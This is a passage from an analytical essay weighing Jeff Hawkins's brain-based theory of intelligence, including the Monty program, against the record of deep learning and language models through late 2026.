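Hawkins's team built Monty, an open-source program and the first product of a long-term research effort called the Thousand Brains Project. Its basic unit is the learning module, a software version of a cortical column. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes each module as a semi-independent system that senses, moves and builds its own models of objects.

When Monty learns a mug, a sensor takes in one small patch of the surface, and the module stores what is there at the matching location in the mug's reference frame. The sensor then moves, and the module updates the location and stores the next patch. Monty changes only the model it is working on, and only at the location it is sensing, so learning about the mug's handle does not change its model of a bowl. A deep learning network stores knowledge in connections that many tasks share, so new training can damage old knowledge.

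To recognize an object, a module compares what it senses at each location with its stored models and rules out the ones that don't fit. It can also use those models to choose where to move next. For example, a curved side could belong to many objects, so the module might check for a handle.

Voting makes this faster, as it does among the columns in Hawkins's theory. All the modules send messages in the same format, so a module that receives touch can compare its candidates with those of a module that receives vision.

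In 2025 the team tested these abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. It found that Monty learned quickly with little computation and compared favorably with deep learning systems on efficiency, even when recognizing objects it had already learned. The results are encouraging for the design, but the tests involved sensing and moving around objects, which are tasks that suit Monty. They also left out unsupervised learning (learning without supplied labels), which the team considers central to Monty's design. The team calls its results a "useful demonstration of the underlying potential" of such systems.

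Monty is the best evidence for any of Hawkins's forecasts about machines. Hawkins said that building the equivalent of a cortical column might take a few years, an estimate he called optimistic. Monty existed by December 2024, a little over three years later, so he was right if he meant only that a column equivalent could be built in that time.

Monty might count as a truly intelligent machine by Hawkins's 2021 definition, though in a very small way, since he doesn't require such a machine to be powerful. It learns by moving, keeps many models, stores them in reference frames, and can add new knowledge without erasing the old. The hardest requirement for it to meet is that the reference frames be general-purpose. Monty's modules can model solid objects, but Hawkins wants the same mechanism to model the behavior of a cat, and eventually mathematics and politics. The team says its modules will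 work "at any level of abstraction" but hasn't yet demonstrated this.

In 2021 Hawkins talked about sending thousands of intelligent machines to Mars to work as engineers and build a habitat for people. In 2025 his group published results on how well its program, Monty, recognizes objects. The team calls Monty "a simple, first-generation implementation".

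## Whether deep learning and language models refute his forecasts

In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote that people would have to extract intelligence from within the brain and that "No other road will get us there." In 2019 Hawkins told Lex Fridman that building fully intelligent machines requires understanding the brain first. This claim has no deadline, but a single truly intelligent machine built some other way would refute it.

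He has sometimes been more cautious. When Sima asked him about ChatGPT in *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, he answered that machines "that understand the way we do" require copying "some of the principles that the brain uses". This is a much weaker claim, because it leaves room for a machine that understands differently. In February 2025, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he was bolder again, saying that truly intelligent machines will not work on the principles of deep learning. He compared his confidence to the early days of mobile computing, when he told conferences that billions of people would own handheld computers and his marketing chief begged him to stop. He was right about handheld computers, but that is weak evidence that he is right about the neocortex.

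Hawkins and Blakeslee knew the objection that a machine could be intelligent without working like a brain, just as airplanes fly without flapping their wings and cars outrun cheetahs without legs. Some philosophers use the term "cognitive wheel" for an AI solution that works nothing like the brain's but is just as good. Hawkins replied that matching the brain's behavior isn't enough, because intelligence is a property of what goes on inside. He thought the way the parts work together mattered, not the neurons themselves, and he accepted that a brain rebuilt from equivalent silicon parts would still have a mind.

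Deep learning is partly rooted in brain science. Fortune (2023) traces the first deep learning models to theories by Donald Hebb and others of how neurons learn, and The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes neuroscience and AI as fields that began together and then diverged. But deep learning is not a success for Hawkins's own approach. In 1986 he decided that any account of the brain had to include time, feedback and the physical structure of the cortex, and the neural networks of the day had none of them. Today's language models handle sequences and have a limited kind of feedback, because they take each word they produce back in as input, but their layers are not modeled on the cortex.

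AI has also helped neuroscience, although Hawkins expected the help to go the other way. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reports that neuroscientists have better tools and models partly because they could "ride the wave" of advances in AI.

### Four tasks from 2004

*On Intelligence* describes several jobs that brain-based machines might do, including understanding speech, driving, predicting the shapes of proteins and discovering mathematical proofs. These four make a good test because computers of the time did them badly or not at all.

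Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote of the first two that they were "not saying we will definitely build smart cars or machines that understand language", only that such machines seemed possible. On proteins, they wrote only that a machine "might be able" to solve the problem. So none of these is a failed forecast. These examples matter to the "no other road" claim because Hawkins had explained why ordinary computers couldn't do such things.

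Hawkins's example for speech was a request to move his daughter's Sunday basketball game to ten in the morning. A computer might need to know which Sunday he meant, where she went to school and that "Menlo vs. St. Joe" in the calendar was a basketball game. Deep learning has since become the dominant method for speech recognition, and language models can work out what such a request means and act on it. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) describes personal agents called Dots that send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect.

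Deep learning's success at driving is less complete. Waymo's driverless cars, which rely heavily on deep learning, give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. But on November 11 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

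Waymo has not met the standard Hawkins and Blakeslee set, which was driving well "on all types of roads and in all kinds of traffic conditions". They expected the hard part to be understanding what unusual sights mean, such as a puff of smoke far ahead or a ball rolling into the street. A row of patrol cars blocking a freeway is another such sight. Still, a car can be safer than a person on most trips without handling every strange scene as a person would.

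Hawkins imagined a superintelligent machine that would understand proteins through senses tuned to molecules. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a deep learning system trained on known protein structures, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had no general intelligence and did not learn through movement. Hawkins was right that a machine could find patterns in proteins that people couldn't, but AlphaFold 2 did so without a cortex-like design.

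The fourth task is the most awkward for him. Hawkins and Blakeslee dismissed early theorem-proving programs because they found only simple theorems that people already knew. They wrote that a machine that discovers proofs would have to learn from experience, apply old insights to new problems and be "generally flexible and open-ended". On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's language model, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

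Alpöge guided the approach, but he also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Such a system seems able to apply old insights to new problems.

In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee wrote that computers failed at spoken language "because they do not understand what is being said". Computers now succeed, so either they understand, and an approach other than his has gone at least part of the way to intelligence, or the tasks never required understanding and the explanation was wrong. Hawkins takes the second view. He told Sima that recent AI seems impressive only because there was so little progress for so long, and that people will come to treat it like a calculator. This is consistent with his definition of intelligence, but it means he can no longer use these tasks as examples of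 what requires intelligence.

### His case against language models

In interviews since ChatGPT's release, Hawkins has based his argument on three main premises: that language models don't learn continuously, don't learn through movement and have no model of the world underlying the words.

Hawkins is largely right about continuous learning. Companies normally freeze a language model's internal connections before releasing it, and later conversations don't change them. Viviane Clay, who directs the Thousand Brains Project, explained on The Jim Rutt Show why this is hard to fix. In standard deep learning, engineers treat each training example as independent of the last, so they can shuffle the examples and show them to the model many times. Someone exploring a room can't shuffle what they see, because each movement determines what they see next. Hawkins added that people learn a new tool from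 a few experiences without forgetting their other tools.

The best reply is that a model with fixed connections can still learn during a task. It can read an unfamiliar document, use the contents and change its approach when something fails. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. It could hardly have done this without learning from the results as they came in.

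The model retains what it learns this way only while the information remains in the text it is working with or in notes it can reread. This limitation is a good reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence. A person who can no longer form lasting memories can still reason, and Hawkins once had no objection to an intelligent car with a frozen memory.

Hawkins told Sima that without being able to move and interact with the world, ChatGPT would "forever be limited in what it can do". He has defended the importance of movement for decades. Vision researchers used to object that people can recognize a picture that appears too briefly for their eyes to move. He answers that people can recognize things that quickly because many cortical columns vote at once, but that the columns must first learn their models through movement.

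This may be true of brains, but it isn't true of machines in general. Image-recognition networks learn to identify cats and cups from still photographs. Newer systems also act. AI agents now browse the web, and Hawkins himself counts virtual movement as movement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to move a project of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Such work consists largely of changing code, running it and seeing what happens.

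The premise holds up much better against the chatbots of 2023 than against the agents of 2026. Hawkins could fairly answer that these agents first learn from an enormous amount of text and only later learn to act, whereas a child acts from the start. The agents also don't obviously track where they are in a reference frame, which is the purpose of movement in his theory.

The third premise matters most. Hawkins told Sima that chatbots "only know the statistics of text" and can only play back text based on what people have written. Clay made the argument more carefully. She said that in the brain, the word for an object connects to models the person has already built by seeing, hearing and touching, whereas a language model starts with the words.

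But learning the statistics of text well enough may require a model of what the text is about. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without giving it the board or the rules. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match, which showed that it had built a model of the board and was using it.

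In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found something closer to ordinary knowledge. They recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of real places from the activity of language models trained on text. Hawkins's own example of a reference frame is a map of where places lie in relation to one another. Neither study shows that language models have general-purpose reference frames that could represent objects such as a stapler or a cat, and a model may not use a map that researchers can extract from it. But together the studies show that "only the statistics of text" is a poor description of what language models learn.

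The idea that models merely play back human text has held up less well. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

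Hawkins also objects that none of this is thinking. The announcement for Life With Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent* summarizes his view of deep learning as "just fancy pattern matching". Antikythera's *Generality* compares a chatbot that answers at once to fast, automatic human thought, because it tends to take the same shortcuts. When a prompt makes the chatbot work through the steps first, it behaves more like a person reasoning slowly. This is a similarity in behavior, so it wouldn't persuade Hawkins, but he would need to explain what the steps are doing if they aren't a kind of reasoning.

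Other prominent researchers share Hawkins's doubts about language models. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's view that large language models are not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. On the BBC program The Artificial Human, which also interviewed Hawkins, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge explained why he considers language models a hack (*Are Large Language Models a Dead End?*, 2026). But doubting language models doesn't commit anyone to reverse engineering the neocortex, and LeCun is himself one of the pioneers of deep learning.

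### The Chinese Room and the next word

Hawkins's 2004 book contains a good argument against him. In its fifth chapter, he and Blakeslee return to Searle's Chinese Room and conclude that "Prediction, not behavior, is the proof of intelligence." They write that if the room contained a memory system like the cortex's and could predict the next characters and what would happen next in the story, "we could say with confidence" that it understood both Chinese and the story.

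Their account of how people understand speech sounds a lot like a description of a language model. When someone at a diner says "please pass me the", the listener's brain expects "salt", "pepper" and "mustard" all at once, and would notice an error if the next word were "sidewalk". A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability. Its first stage of training adjusts its connections to make the text that actually came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that text, so it is far larger when the model was confidently wrong than when it gave the right answer almost as much probability as its top prediction.

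A language model therefore learns to predict the next characters of a text. Predicting the course of a story is harder, but it's part of the same task. Near the end of a detective novel, a model can better predict the name that follows "the murderer was" if it has kept track of the characters, the clues and who was lying.

One defense of Hawkins is that he never thought just any next-word predictor would understand. Speech recognition programs in 2004 already used the probabilities of word transitions, and he and Blakeslee called this "a very simple form of prediction" in systems that were "still dumb". But they wanted an improved system that would follow phrases and ideas as well as single words, and modern language models do that.

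The better defense is that the room was supposed to contain a *similar* memory system, meaning one like the cortex. They said such a memory has to store sequences, recall them from partial or imperfect cues, and store knowledge in a form general enough to apply to new situations. Language models do all three to a considerable degree. But they don't use the cortex's machinery, so they fail if "similar" requires it. That requirement would also mean prediction isn't the proof of intelligence, since two systems could predict equally well and only one would count as intelligent.

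Language models arguably meet the standard in that passage, or come close enough that Hawkins needs a further reason to exclude them. The four attributes in his 2021 definition give him several. He published that definition before ChatGPT existed and based it on his work on the cortex, so he didn't devise it to exclude chatbots. It also has some support in the earlier book, where he warns that a machine would need humanlike experience to fully understand human language.

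However, this change brings the claim of "no other road" closer to being true by definition. A rival method could meet the 2004 standard by predicting well, but to meet the later one it must have features that Hawkins found by studying the brain.

### What the models of 2026 get wrong

Some recent evidence fits Hawkins's view. Kelly and other Google researchers (November 2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people, starting with ones that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text questions.

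This is roughly the weakness Hawkins would expect in systems that learned mostly from words. But the 73 percent is a share of the mistakes, and the best models made few. The exam also can't show that a lack of movement caused them. The models may have had worse training in vision than in language, and no brain-based machine has done better on such questions.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied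 on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Continuous learning might help with some of this, because a model usually starts without the months of experience that teach an employee what colleagues consider a key finding. That is a guess, but it is more promising for Hawkins than anything in the mathematics results.

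These gaps look like uneven intelligence rather than a lack of it. In 2004 Hawkins and Blakeslee complained that each successful AI program was good only at the one thing it was designed for. That complaint no longer fits, since people use Claude for proofs, programming and choosing experiments. Hawkins also can't argue that unevenness rules out intelligence, because he counts a mouse as intelligent. He and Blakeslee even expected something like this unevenness, writing that it would be far easier to build machines that surpass people in physics and mathematics than to build the "walking, talking robots" of fiction. They were right about mathematics and walking, but talking turned out to be much easier than they thought.

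Hawkins could reply that test results can't settle the question because behavior isn't the measure of intelligence, but then language models' failures can't count against them either. If behavior is evidence, as he assumes when he infers that birds and octopuses have reference frames, then the proofs are strong evidence for language models, and the claim that there is "no other road" is hard to defend.

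Hawkins's case has held up best on how much experience a machine needs. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt proposed a test in which a machine would have to learn to drive with two weeks of practice and only the driving data that a 17-year-old of slightly below average intelligence has picked up from the back seat and the sidewalk. Clay agreed that deep learning was the wrong tool for this, and Waymo's cars needed far more data than any teenager gets. Nobody has built a machine that passes the test, whether using Hawkins's approach or another.
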